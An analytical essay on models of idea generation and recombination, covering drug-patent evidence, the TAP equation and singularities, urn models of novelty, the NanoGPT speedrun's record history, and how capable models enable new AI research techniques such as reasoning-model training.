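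Changes in patent law could account for some of the rise. Jones therefore also uses a measure by Kelly and colleagues, who analysed the text of patents to identify breakthroughs that differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones. The annual number of breakthroughs rose more than 20-fold over the 20th century, though it was fairly stable between 1950 and 1980 and then increased about eightfold by 2002. Computers and electronics contributed a lot to this increase, but even without them breakthroughs grew 2% a year after 1950. The total number of patents also rose in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, before most of the legal changes.

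This is fairly good evidence against a constant flow of ideas and weaker evidence for recombination. In a search model with a fixed distribution, more records per year mean the growth rate of draws is rising, and recombination is one possible cause. But the number of separate products may also have grown, and each product has its own record to break. The technology classes only partly control for this, since a class can contain many products.

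Jones cites more direct evidence on combinations from Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas. They found that about half of American patents in the 1800s combined older technologies in a new way, and that more than three quarters have done so in recent decades. Inventors seem to recombine more than they once did, but this could be because new ingredients have become harder to find.

### New parts and new combinations in drug research

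Teng examined this possibility with data on 13,786 patented anti-allergic drugs from 310 firms. He used an algorithm to split each molecule into its functional groups, which serve as the ingredients. A drug counts as novel if it contains a group that no earlier drug in the data had. It counts as a recombination if all its groups are known but the firm has never used them together. The remaining drugs are refinements, which reuse a combination the firm has already used.

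Between 1990 and 2010, the share of novel drugs fell from 20% to 8%, while the share of recombinations rose from 68% to 82%. Firms patented roughly 650 drugs a year over the period, so recombinations largely replaced novel drugs in the total. Counting only recombinations that are new to the whole market, not just to the firm, lowers their average share from 79% to 65%. The database has limited coverage before 1985, so some groups that look new in the early 1990s may have appeared in older drugs that it lacks. This would exaggerate the decline in novelty.

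The substitution may be harmful. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, Teng estimates that the market value of patents on novel drugs was 183% higher than that of patents on refinements. The premium was 95% for recombinations that brought in a group from another firm and 73% for those that used only the firm's own groups. Among drugs that never reached trials, he found no systematic difference.

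Firms that had used 1% more functional groups patented about 1.1% more drugs over the next five years, or 0.9% more after Teng controlled for firm size. Patents therefore increased much more slowly than the number of possible combinations, as one would expect if firms can develop only a small fraction of them.

Teng built a model of competing firms and fitted it to the data to test whether recombination crowds out novelty. When he made it impossible for firms to recombine their own ingredients, established firms produced 12% more innovations with ingredients new to them, but the total rate of innovation fell by 30%. In the model, recombination therefore crowds out some novelty but adds far more innovation than it displaces. When he also ruled out combinations with ingredients from other firms, growth fell by about 80% at once and eventually to zero.

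Teng assumes that as the pool of known ingredients grows, a firm's next discovery is increasingly likely to be something another firm already knows. Largely because of this assumption, growth in his model has to fall to zero without recombination. The 30% figure is more informative about crowding out, although it comes from a simulation, not an experiment on real firms.

Teng and Jones also reach opposite conclusions about a field that stops finding new ingredients. In Jones's model, researchers have already evaluated every recipe, so the best one can't improve until a new ingredient arrives. In Teng's, firms can keep growing by recombining what is known, because each new product replaces an old one and counts as progress. The data on drug values don't show which is right, because Teng reports the premium on recombinations only for the period as a whole. A premium that shrank as new functional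 groups became rarer would favour Jones.

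## Models in which each discovery makes new ones possible

Jones's equations leave out which discoveries lead to which. Other researchers have built models that include this, in which every discovery enlarges the set of possible next discoveries.

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced the adjacent possible in his work on molecular and biological evolution. A mixture of chemicals can produce only the new molecules that are one reaction away from those already in it. Once a new molecule forms, it can take part in other reactions, making further molecules possible. *Biocosmology* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) argues that the number of possible states of living systems can grow rapidly as life becomes more complex, though it describes its results as far from firmly established.

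Writers on innovation later applied the concept to technology, where it might explain why progress was so slow at first. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) says that human ancestors had perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool 2.6 million years ago. Their descendants had several hundred by about 15,000 years ago, and people today have billions of kinds of goods.

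### The TAP equation

Kauffman and his co-authors describe this pattern with the TAP equation, named after the theory of the adjacent possible. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, write it as

M(t+1) = (1 − μ) · M(t) + Σ α_i · C(M(t), i), summed over i = 2, 3, …, M(t)

*M* is the number of existing items, which can be tools, molecules or ideas. The loss rate μ is the share of them that disappears each period, as carriages did after the invention of the car. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *M*. Ten items give 45 pairs, 120 triples and 210 sets of four. The coefficient α_i is the fraction of sets of *i* items that yield a new item in a period, and it usually falls as *i* rises because larger sets are harder to combine. If α_i is 0.01 for pairs and 0.0001 for triples, ten items produce 0.45 new items a period from pairs and 0.012 from triples.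 Some versions start the sum at *i* = 1 to include new items made by modifying a single old one.

The TAP equation can produce extremely fast growth. If every combination succeeds and nothing is lost, two items become 3, then 7, then 127, and after one more period about 10^38. This is partly because the equation counts old combinations again in every period, whereas Weitzman counted only new pairs. But Cortês and colleagues show that correcting for this barely slows the growth. A more important difference is that testing combinations uses no resources in the TAP equation, so processing capacity is unlimited. Cortês and colleagues suggest that a future version could limit growth by the number of inventors.

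### When growth becomes infinite, and when it doesn't

The simplest case has only pairs and no losses. There are about M²/2 pairs, so in continuous time

dM/dt = α · M²/2

Dividing by M² and integrating from the initial stock M₀ gives

1/M₀ − 1/M = αt/2, and therefore M(t) = M₀ / (1 − αM₀t/2)

*M* becomes infinite at t = 2/(αM₀), where the denominator reaches zero. If the stock starts at 10 items and α is 0.01, this happens after 20 periods. The stock doubles in the first 10 periods, again in the next 5, and again in the next 2.5. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) derive the same type of curve from the TAP equation in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* and point out that the infinity comes from treating time as continuous.

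The table compares this curve with a version in which items discovered in one round can't enter combinations until the next.

| Period | Items in continuous time | Items in discrete rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 19 |
| 15 | 40 | 33 |
| 19 | 200 | 71 |
| 20 | Infinite | 96 |
| 25 | – | About 21,000 |
| 30 | – | About 7 × 10^66 |

When the model runs in discrete rounds, *M* is still finite at period 20 and at every later period, because each round adds a finite number of items to a finite stock. But *M* grows much faster than exponentially. Towards the end, each round roughly doubles the number of digits in *M*.

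Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) applies this reasoning to AI systems that help build their successors. Its central quantity is the generation time, the time one pass through the feedback loop takes. If this time has a lower limit above zero, only a finite number of loops can finish before any given date, so growth can't become infinite by then, however much each loop adds.

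Shortening the loops makes the stock infinite within a finite time only if they shorten quickly enough. If successive loops take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, their total length has no limit, so only finitely many finish by any given date. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and the stock becomes infinite even if each loop adds only one item.

This also applies to the earlier example with an *r* of 2, where *A* became infinite in under two years. The doubling times there shrink towards zero, but the loops don't necessarily do the same. In the table, every round takes the same amount of time, and the stock eventually doubles many times within a single round.

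Forethought thinks loop times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. A new generation of chipmaking equipment can take decades to develop, and a better method of training models can take months. Some loops, such as rewriting the code around a model, take only seconds, but they cover a small part of what makes AI systems better and would probably run out of improvements if nothing else changed. Forethought finds it quite plausible that growth would accelerate while the loops get shorter, settle into a faster exponential, and then level off.

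The growth rate settles only if each loop raises capability by a fixed percentage. In the pairs model that percentage rises, so growth keeps accelerating even when loops have constant length. The argument about loop time therefore rules out infinite growth but not extremely fast growth. A fixed limit on processing capacity is more restrictive because it makes growth linear, as in the example based on Weitzman's model.

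### Losses and ageing

Losses can prevent the explosion, but only by making the whole stock die out. If the pairs model loses a share μ of its items each period, the stock grows only when αM/2 is larger than μ, that is, when *M* exceeds 2μ/α. With an α of 0.01 and losses of 10%, the threshold is 20 items, so a field that starts with 10 shrinks to nothing while one that starts with 30 grows explosively.

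The balance between the two outcomes is unstable. Cortês and colleagues studied a version that starts with two items, where 1% of combinations of every size succeed. Without losses, it explodes after 85 periods. The critical loss rate is 0.5% per period, and even at 0.4999% it still explodes after 686 periods.

Chance also matters when the stock is small. Steel and colleagues simulated a random version with 10 initial items and a 1% loss rate. Seven of ten runs exploded and three died out. Either outcome was still possible until a run reached about 100 items.

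Ageing is a more realistic brake, because old inventions can remain in existence while people stop building on them. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, measure an invention's age by how many inventions have come after it. In one version, the chance of reusing an invention declines gradually with age, and the total number *N* grows according to

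dN/dt ∝ N^(m(1−γ))

Here *m* is the number of older inventions combined into each new one, and γ describes how quickly inventions age. Growth is explosive only if *m*(1 − γ) is above 1. If each invention combines two others, this requires γ to be below 0.5. If γ is 0.6, each invention must combine at least three others.

In another version, inventions fall almost entirely out of use after a certain age. The numbers of usable inventions and usable pairs then stop growing. Growth looks explosive at first but later becomes linear. Something similar could happen in machine learning if new network designs keep making older techniques obsolete, as the Transformer did. An early acceleration would not show whether obsolescence was about to make growth linear.

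### An urn that fills as people draw from it

*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) models the adjacent possible without treating new things as combinations of old ones. The model starts with an urn of coloured balls, in which each colour stands for a word, a song or an idea. At every step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with ρ extra balls of the same colour, which represents the tendency to return to familiar things. If the colour has never been drawn before, they also add ν + 1 balls, each in a different new colour, to represent the possibilities that the novelty has opened up.

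The number of distinct colours drawn, *D*, depends on which process is stronger:

- If ν is smaller than ρ, *D* grows as t^(ν/ρ), where *t* is the number of draws. With ν = 4 and ρ = 8, a hundred times as many draws give ten times as many colours.
- If ν equals ρ, *D* grows as t/log t, which is slightly slower than linear.
- If ν is larger than ρ, *D* grows linearly. With ν = 16 and ρ = 8, about 47% of draws continue to be novelties.

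None of these cases produces an explosion, because each draw can produce at most one novelty. Draws have the same role as tests in Weitzman's model. But whether new colours trigger others still makes a large difference. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) compares the model with an earlier urn by Hoppe, in which new colours appear but don't lead to others. In Hoppe's urn the number of colours grows only logarithmically, like the number of records in a search with a fixed distribution.

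Tria and colleagues compared their model with data on words in Project Gutenberg books, music on Last.fm, edits to Wikipedia and tags on the bookmarking site del.icio.us. In all four, new items kept appearing but became rarer. The number of distinct items grew roughly as a power of the total number of items, with exponents from 0.45 for the books to 0.78 for the tags. For the books, this means that a text ten times as long had about 2.8 times as many different words.

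Growth curves alone don't show that one novelty triggers another, so the study also examined timing. Songs by the same artist came closer together than they would in a randomly shuffled record, and so did related Wikipedia pages. The basic urn can't reproduce this clustering, but a version in which drawing one ball makes related balls more likely can. The study acknowledges that this evidence is indirect, because the data show what people did, not which possibilities each novelty opened up. Many of these novelties were also new only to one person, such as an old song that a listener had never played, and finding something nobody has ever made is a different and probably harder task.

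### How many ideas one discovery uncovers

A simpler way to compare these models is the *uncovering ratio*, *k*, the average number of new workable ideas that one discovery makes available. Suppose that researchers pursue every idea and that *k* stays constant. One discovery leads to *k* others, those lead to k² more, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total including the first is

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

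This gives 2 discoveries for a *k* of 0.5 and 10 for a *k* of 0.9. The total is very sensitive to *k* when *k* is near 1. Raising *k* from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total to 20. In the pure version of fishing out, *k* is zero.

If *k* is above 1, the sum has no limit and the supply of ideas need not end. A chain that starts from one discovery can still die out by chance. For example, if the number of ideas each discovery uncovers follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, the chain has about a 42% chance of dying out. With ten independent starting points, the chance that all the chains die out is less than one in 6,000. These figures are illustrative and are not estimates for a real field.

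A constant *k* is also a strong assumption. In Weitzman's model, *k* is roughly the success rate times the number of existing ideas, so it rises as ideas accumulate. It also rises in the TAP equation, which is why growth there accelerates. Exhaustion or ageing could lower *k*.

Even a *k* well above 1 doesn't guarantee fast progress. In the urn with ν = 4 and ρ = 8, every novelty adds five new colours, so *k* is 5, yet novelties become rarer because most draws repeat old colours. As in an epidemic, the speed of growth also depends on the time between one generation and the next. If *k* is 1.1 and generations of discoveries are a week apart, the number of discoveries per generation grows about 142-fold in a year, whereas it only doubles if *k* is 2 and generations are a year apart.

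### Counting discoveries and explaining curves

The main weakness of all these models is that they count novelties without measuring their value. In Steel and colleagues' application to human tools, a needle and the International Space Station each add one to *M*. How much the best method improves depends on the distribution of those values, which the TAP equation and the urn leave out.

The same problem affects *k*. Suppose *k* is 1.2, so the number of discoveries grows by a fifth each generation, but each discovery is worth only two thirds as much as the one that led to it. Each generation's total value is then 0.8 times that of the last, and the value of all generations combined never exceeds five times that of the first discovery, even though the number of discoveries grows without limit.

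Fitting a model to historical data doesn't show which mechanism produced the growth. Steel and colleagues note that world economic output has the long flat stretch and sudden rise that their model produces, but they concede that an ordinary growth process would give the same shape if outside changes, such as mass production, had raised its growth rate over a century or two.

World population is a clearer example. Bellina and colleagues fit it with the pairs equation on the grounds that reproduction involves pairs. This explanation is doubtful because births depend on the number of actual couples, not possible ones. The economist Michael Kremer had already obtained the same kind of curve in 1993 from a model of population and productivity growth.

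Researchers have also explained the growth in American patents in conflicting ways. Solé and colleagues fitted an explosive curve to the later part of the record and got a singularity in 2027, but they warn that it is hard to decide which years to include. Earlier periods gave exponential or slower growth. Bellina and colleagues treat growth since 1900 as exponential and explain it without ageing. In their account, it comes from combining technology codes, the categories that patent offices assign to inventions. The number of these codes grew linearly until 1980.

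Predicted dates of singularities are similarly unreliable. A 1960 paper calculated that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Bellina and colleagues repeat that paper's observation that Charlemagne, using data up to the year 800, would have put the date 300 years ahead, and Napoleon only 30 years ahead.

A record of which discoveries built on which others would be more informative than a growth curve. Steel and colleagues counted how many later items descended from each item in a simulation. The counts roughly followed a power law, in which many items had few descendants and a small number had very many. They proposed comparing this pattern with patent data.

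## Where improvements in small language-model training came from

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in training a small language model, has left a public record of which discoveries built on which. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's code repository (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), contestants train a model on eight Nvidia H100 processors until its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest program wins. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Contestants can change almost anything except the text, and each attempt starts from the code of the fastest program so far.

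The contest began in May 2024 with a 45-minute training run that reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. By March 2026, according to METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

Training time is only roughly the inverse of algorithmic efficiency, *A*, because a program can also get faster by using the processors better. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimates that better processor use contributed a factor of only about 1.1 to the speedup. The rest came from doing fewer operations, so the speedup at this scale is mostly a rise in *A*.

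### Borrowed and invented ideas

In April 2026 a METR researcher classified each record by the origin of its main idea, with help from Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

| Origin | Meaning | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | Taken directly from a paper or library | Flash Attention 3, a software library | 6.7-fold |
| Adapted | Existing work with significant changes | Skip connections from image models | 3.0-fold |
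| Invented | The core idea originated in the contest | The Muon optimizer | 1.6-fold |

These factors multiply because each improvement speeds up a program that earlier ones already made faster. Their product is 32, which matches the total of 31 apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for just over half of the gain and invented ones for about a seventh.

METR also rated how non-obvious each idea was. Shallow changes, such as tuning a setting, and moderate ones together made training about 21 times faster. Deep ideas and breakthroughs account for the remaining factor of only about 1.5.

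The baseline followed a design from 2019, so much of the early progress came from applying techniques that other researchers had published since. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, Muon, compared with 33% of the later ones.

The factor of 1.6 makes the later inventions look less useful than they were. Muon's first record accounts for a factor of 1.26, so the other 19 or so inventions together made training about 1.27 times faster. But all the records after the 20th, whatever their origin, made training only about 2.1 times faster. Inventions were a third of those records and produced roughly a third of the gain. Their combined gain is small because most of them came late, when improvements of every kind were small.

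In Teng's data on drugs, the share of novel products fell over time, whereas the share of inventions rose among these training improvements. But METR counts an idea as an invention even if all its ingredients are old, and Teng would call such an idea a recombination.

### Muon

Muon is an optimizer, a rule for adjusting a model's weights during training. It starts from a proposed change *G* to a matrix of weights. We can write *G* as *USVᵀ*, where *U* and *V* describe directions and *S* lists how strongly *G* acts along each. Muon replaces *G* with approximately *UVᵀ*, so the weights change by about the same amount in every direction.

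Calculating *U* and *V* exactly would take too long. Muon instead uses matrix multiplications that have the following effect on each strength *s*, and repeats them five times:

s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, and then stays between about 0.7 and 1.1. Jordan and colleagues found that this imprecision hardly matters. They report that Muon needs about a third less training data than Adam, the usual optimizer, and adds less than 2% to the running time.

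METR rates Muon a breakthrough, but many of its parts already existed. Its repeated calculation belongs to a family of methods dating to a 1933 paper by Günther Schulz. In 2024 Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse suggested using it to speed up Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, and Bernstein sent Jordan's group a draft. The group combined the method with momentum, a standard technique that carries over part of earlier updates. The group had worked out many of the details in a different speedrun, for image classifiers. Muon is a recombination by Weitzman's standards, although making the parts work together took a lot of experimenting.

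Muon's first record, in October 2024, cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Within two weeks, records 4 and 6 had improved Muon and spread its calculations across the eight processors. Those two records together made training 30% faster, a slightly larger gain than Muon's first record. At least four more of the first 41 records included changes to Muon. Record 38 replaced its repeated calculation with a newer method called Polar Express and cut the time by 0.3%. Record 41 introduced NorMuon and cut it by 0.6%. NorMuon is one of several similar extensions that researchers have proposed, according to varunneal, who set record 38.

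Muon therefore made at least six further improvements available, an uncovering ratio well above 1. Recombination opened a new line of work, but the later improvements within it were worth far less than the first two, which is something like fishing out.

### Skip connections

A skip connection carries a signal past some of a network's layers. U-Net, an image-processing network, uses these connections to link the first layer to the last, the second to the second-last, and so on. Record 11 applied this pattern to the speedrun's Transformer and also doubled the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. The time fell from 7.8 to 7.2 minutes.

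Record 14 drew on another source and introduced value embeddings, which feed extra information about each token into attention. Attention is the mechanism that lets a Transformer relate tokens to one another. Four days later, record 15 arranged the value embeddings in the U-Net pattern. Along with some code optimisations, this cut the time by 10%. Value embeddings and the U-Net pattern had both entered the code within the previous month, so before then nobody could have made this change to the record program in one step. This is probably the contest's clearest example of the adjacent possible. Records 16 and 17 then modified the value embeddings again.

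Contestants were still working on skip connections a year after they introduced them. Record 32, which an AI system helped to write, improved how the model controls the strength of these connections. Record 40 added Backout, which lets the model remove the contribution of its first eight layers just before predicting. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that Backout saved about two seconds.

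### Bigram Hash Embedding

A bigram is a pair of neighbouring tokens. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows about 2.5 billion bigrams, too many for a small model to store separate information about each. ClassicLarry (2026), in *New Record*, used hashing, a quick calculation that assigns every pair to one of about 250,000 slots. Many pairs share a slot, but most possible pairs rarely occur in real text, so few of the clashes matter. The model learns a vector for each slot and adds it to its calculations at every layer.

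This became record 62 in January 2026 and cut the time from 104.9 to 99.3 seconds. About half a second of the saving came from fixing a bug. ClassicLarry also tried more elaborate versions, with groups of three tokens or several hashes at once, but the simple one worked better.

The idea of hashing embeddings came from a 2017 paper, which ClassicLarry found after reading discussions of Engram, a recent design by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The method for adding the bigram vectors came from the contest itself, where the program had used skip connections since record 9 to feed ordinary token embeddings into every layer.

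Both ingredients had been available for 14 months before anyone set a record by combining them. Engram may have been needed to draw attention to the old paper, but the combination was technically possible without it. This delay is consistent with the view that good combinations are plentiful and people are slow to find them, but also with the view that the stock of ideas is fixed and this one happened to be hard to spot.

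The discovery created new problems to work on. Passing the extra parameters between processors took time, so another contributor tried sending only the ones that had changed. The first version made training about 1.5 seconds slower, and a revised one was still 0.2 seconds slower. Someone else suspected that an older technique, which mixes each token's embedding with the previous token's, had become redundant. A first run without it was faster, but repeated runs showed that the speedup was due to luck.

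Ideas from the contest have also spread to other contests. dexhunter's *Record*, an entry in OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest for very small models, combines Muon, bigram hashing and U-Net skip connections.

### Smaller improvements, more often

The recorded times show how much each record contributed on average. The table leaves out the effect of a change in the timing rules after record 21.

| Records | Period | Time at start and end (minutes) | Average cut per record | Average cut per month |
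|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–20 | May 2024 – January 2025 | 45 to 2.99 | 13% | 30% |
| 21–41 | January – October 2025 | 2.99 to 2.35 | 1.3% | 3% |
| 42–62 | October 2025 – January 2026 | 2.35 to 1.66 | 1.6% | 11% |
| 63–77 | January – March 2026 | 1.66 to 1.43 | 1.0% | About 7% |

The gain per record fell about tenfold after the 20th record and has since stayed roughly level. Progress per month recovered because contestants set records more often. The contest continued after METR's count, and by June 2026 the record was 77.34 seconds (Wang, 2026).

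Early contestants could draw on ideas that other researchers had developed in the five years between GPT-2 and the start of the contest, so the early drop in gains is not good evidence that new ideas were becoming harder to find. The first 20 records mostly show how quickly people can adopt published ideas. The later records are more informative about the discovery of new ideas, and their gains do not decline steeply.

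The contest's 77 records are also hard to reconcile with one version of fishing out, in which each attempt is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. Setting that many records would take about 10^33 draws. Contestants need far fewer attempts because they modify the best program instead of starting again. But the records could still fit another version, in which people collect small, separate improvements one at a time from a large fixed stock.

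Some late improvements depended on earlier ones. *New WR 128.8s* (ClassicLarry, 2025) describes a change to how attention works over long stretches of text. The change applies to the long attention windows that earlier records had added, so it would have made no sense in the original program.

### Failed attempts and unmeasured effort

The contest's record barely improved for most of the first half of 2025. One reader of *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* commented that the contest had seemed saturated after a 15-fold gain. Progress then sped up again, and one contestant, ClassicLarry, set nine of the 16 records numbered 26 to 41. The contest may have stalled because few people were working on it rather than because ideas had run out. Nobody has measured how many hours or how much compute the contestants used, so we can't calculate *r* from these records.

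The official history also leaves out failures. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) is a rare account of them. djdumpling and two classmates at Yale tried a couple of dozen kinds of change and set one record, which cut the training time from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds. If that is typical, roughly one idea in 25 succeeds, and a successful idea cuts the time by less than 1%.

Most of the students' failed attempts replaced an existing part of the program. Other contestants had tuned those parts for months, and an untuned replacement usually did worse. In one experiment the students let the model adjust the strength of its attention, and it soon returned to almost exactly the existing setting. The change that worked added something new. Attention normally gives each token back some information about itself that the model already has, and the students let the model learn how much of it to remove.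 djdumpling concludes that the program is close to the best possible in directions people have already explored, but not in new ones. This fits the idea that old lines of research run out while new ideas open others, but it is only one team's experience.

Earlier successes had also made some ideas unusable by shortening the training run. It now took fewer than 1,500 steps, and several newer optimizers need more than that to warm up. djdumpling suggests that they might still work on the contest's second track, which uses a larger model.

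METR's classification is open to error because one person made the judgements, with AI help, and many records combine several changes. Record 5 combined four changes and made training 1.47 times faster, but *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists it only as a change of architecture. Reclassifying one record of that size would shift almost as much of the speedup as METR attributes to all the inventions together. The finding that imported ideas accounted for most of the speedup would probably hold after a few such changes, but the exact factors are uncertain.

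### Do the improvements work in larger models?

The contest's second track, for a model of 350 million parameters, is a good test of whether the small model's improvements also work on a larger one. Its baseline took 5.8 hours. In January 2025 Jordan scaled up the small model's program and cut this to 29.3 minutes in one step, a 12-fold speedup. The small model's speedup at that point was 15-fold, so most of the gain carried over to a model nearly three times as large.

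In an earlier experiment, Jordan and colleagues scaled the October 2024 program up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning for $233, compared with $576 for the baseline. Muon has since spread to much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 from Chinese developers. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the original baseline, also has a project called nanochat for training a GPT-2-level model cheaply. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that many recent improvements to nanochat came from the speedrun.

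Other improvements probably won't transfer. Jordan expects that some techniques that impose extra structure on the network, such as capping the scores it gives to possible next tokens, won't. In an earlier study by Gundlach and colleagues, the largest gains came from algorithms whose benefits grow strongly with scale. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that none of the speedrun's algorithms clearly belongs to this group. A contest that fixes the data and the target loss is unlikely to reward such algorithms, because they may bring little benefit in a run that lasts a minute and a half.

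## Research directions that only capable models make possible

Some techniques that developers use with large models would be useless with the speedrun's model. A model at the level of the smallest GPT-2 can't reliably grade another model's answers, and its essays would be poor training data. Researchers could use models for these jobs only after models had become much better.

Stronger AI may add new ingredients to research as well as speed up existing work. Let G(c) be the gain from using a technique with a model of capability c. The technique has a capability threshold c* if G is zero or negative below c* and positive above it. In Weitzman's model, such a technique would add new pairs of ideas to test once models passed c*, while faster work would only let researchers test more of the existing pairs.

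The technique itself need not be new. Someone may have tried it years earlier and found that it did little.

### Techniques that began to work late

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. When Google researchers described it in 2022, it helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly.

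Written reasoning also gave researchers something to train. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to correct ones. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, note that earlier versions of this method stopped improving after a few rounds. In 2025, DeepSeek got much larger gains with its R1 model, which began to search through alternatives in its written reasoning. A more sophisticated algorithm probably doesn't explain the difference, because DeepSeek used a simplified version of a standard one. A better starting model probably helped, and more compute may have too.

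The result was a new type of system, the reasoning model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Reasoning models are much more expensive to run because they write at length before answering.

Gandhi's group relied on two other techniques that need capable models: having models write training data and having them grade text. The group chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 1,200 puzzle solutions in each of several reasoning styles because it reliably followed instructions about style. For grading, Qwen-2.5-32B read 200,000 mathematical documents and checked each for four kinds of reasoning. At a minute per check, one person working full time would need more than six years. The group picked Qwen-2.5-32B, and GPT-4o-mini for grading the puzzle solutions, partly for their low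 cost. Neither was the strongest model of its time, so models well below the frontier seem capable of simple grading.

Tool-using agents, which can run code and edit files, became useful to AI developers more recently. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, estimates of how much AI sped up engineering at that time were not conclusively above zero, and one influential study found that it slowed programmers down. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents and similar uses had grown 100-fold in six months. This spending is perhaps better evidence than the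 surveys, although a company can also overestimate its return.

None of these histories isolates capability as the cause. Models, training methods, software and compute all improved together.

### Two small models with the same training

Gandhi and colleagues ran a more controlled test of why reinforcement learning works on some models and not others. They gave the same training to two models with about 3 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The task was Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player can get 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 by calculating (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

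The models trained for 250 steps and made four attempts at each puzzle. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and an answer in the right format earned a bonus of 0.1. Both models started with similarly low scores. After about 30 steps, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

The group looked for the difference in four habits of reasoning:

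- Verification means checking a result.
- Backtracking means giving up an approach that isn't working.
- Subgoal setting means splitting a problem into steps.
- Backward chaining means working back from the target.

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed them more often than the smaller Llama but still rarely backtracked. A larger model therefore doesn't necessarily have the habits it needs.

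These habits matter because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in successful attempts. With 256 puzzles in a batch, each step produces 1,024 attempts. A model that backtracks in 1% of them does so about ten times per step, and some of those attempts may succeed. If it backtracks only once in 100,000 attempts, the whole run will contain just two or three examples. Whether a model is capable enough for this technique therefore depends partly on how often it already shows the useful behaviour.

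To test this explanation, the group primed Llama by training it briefly on 1,000 of Claude's solutions before the reinforcement learning. They also tried several controls.

| What Llama trained on first | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| Solutions with empty or placeholder reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Solutions that showed the habits | Similar to Qwen or better |
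| Solutions that showed the habits but had wrong answers | The same as with correct answers |
| Mathematical text rich in the habits | Similar to Qwen |
| Mathematical text with few of the habits | Little improvement |

The placeholder control shows that longer answers alone didn't help. The wrong answers rule out the possibility that Llama simply learned solutions from a stronger model. When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened Llama's use of verification and backtracking, while the other two habits gradually disappeared.

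This is good evidence that a small addition can make a training method usable, but the reinforcement learning used only one game and two small models. Every set of priming examples with the habits included backtracking, so the study doesn't show whether the other habits would have been enough without it. Qwen-2.5-32B had also rewritten the mathematical text into questions, reasoning and answers, so the models weren't trained on it in its natural form.

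The result is mixed evidence for the claim about thresholds. Llama crossed the threshold without becoming larger, and learning from wrong solutions alone had hardly improved its play before then. General capability is therefore too crude a measure of whether a technique will work. But a stronger model wrote the examples, so a capable model can make a research direction possible for weaker ones.

### More compute without more ideas

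Growth in compute is a simpler explanation for many new directions. Suppose researchers already know many techniques, and each needs some minimum amount of compute to be useful. As compute grows, more of them start to work, even if nobody has a new idea. In this case, hardware spending expands the adjacent possible, and earlier discoveries don't contribute to the expansion.

The priming experiment is a counterexample to the strongest version of this explanation. Training on 1,000 short solutions takes very little compute, yet it closed the gap with Qwen. Claude, which wrote the solutions, took a great deal of compute to train, but people could probably have written them by hand, since wrong solutions worked as well as right ones.

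For improvements in pretraining, the compute explanation has much better support. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and compared how their loss fell as compute increased. Above a floor that no model can beat, the loss of each type follows a power law:

old algorithm: L = a · C^(−α)
new algorithm: L = b · C^(−α′)

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute the old algorithm would need to match the new one. The advantage of the new algorithm is the ratio of the two amounts:

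C_old / C_new = m · C_new^(α′/α − 1)

Here *m* is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the advantage is the same at every scale. If α′ is a third larger than α, the advantage grows with the cube root of compute. In that case, if compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the rate the study uses for frontier models, the measured advantage grows about 1.6-fold a year without any discoveries after the new algorithm.

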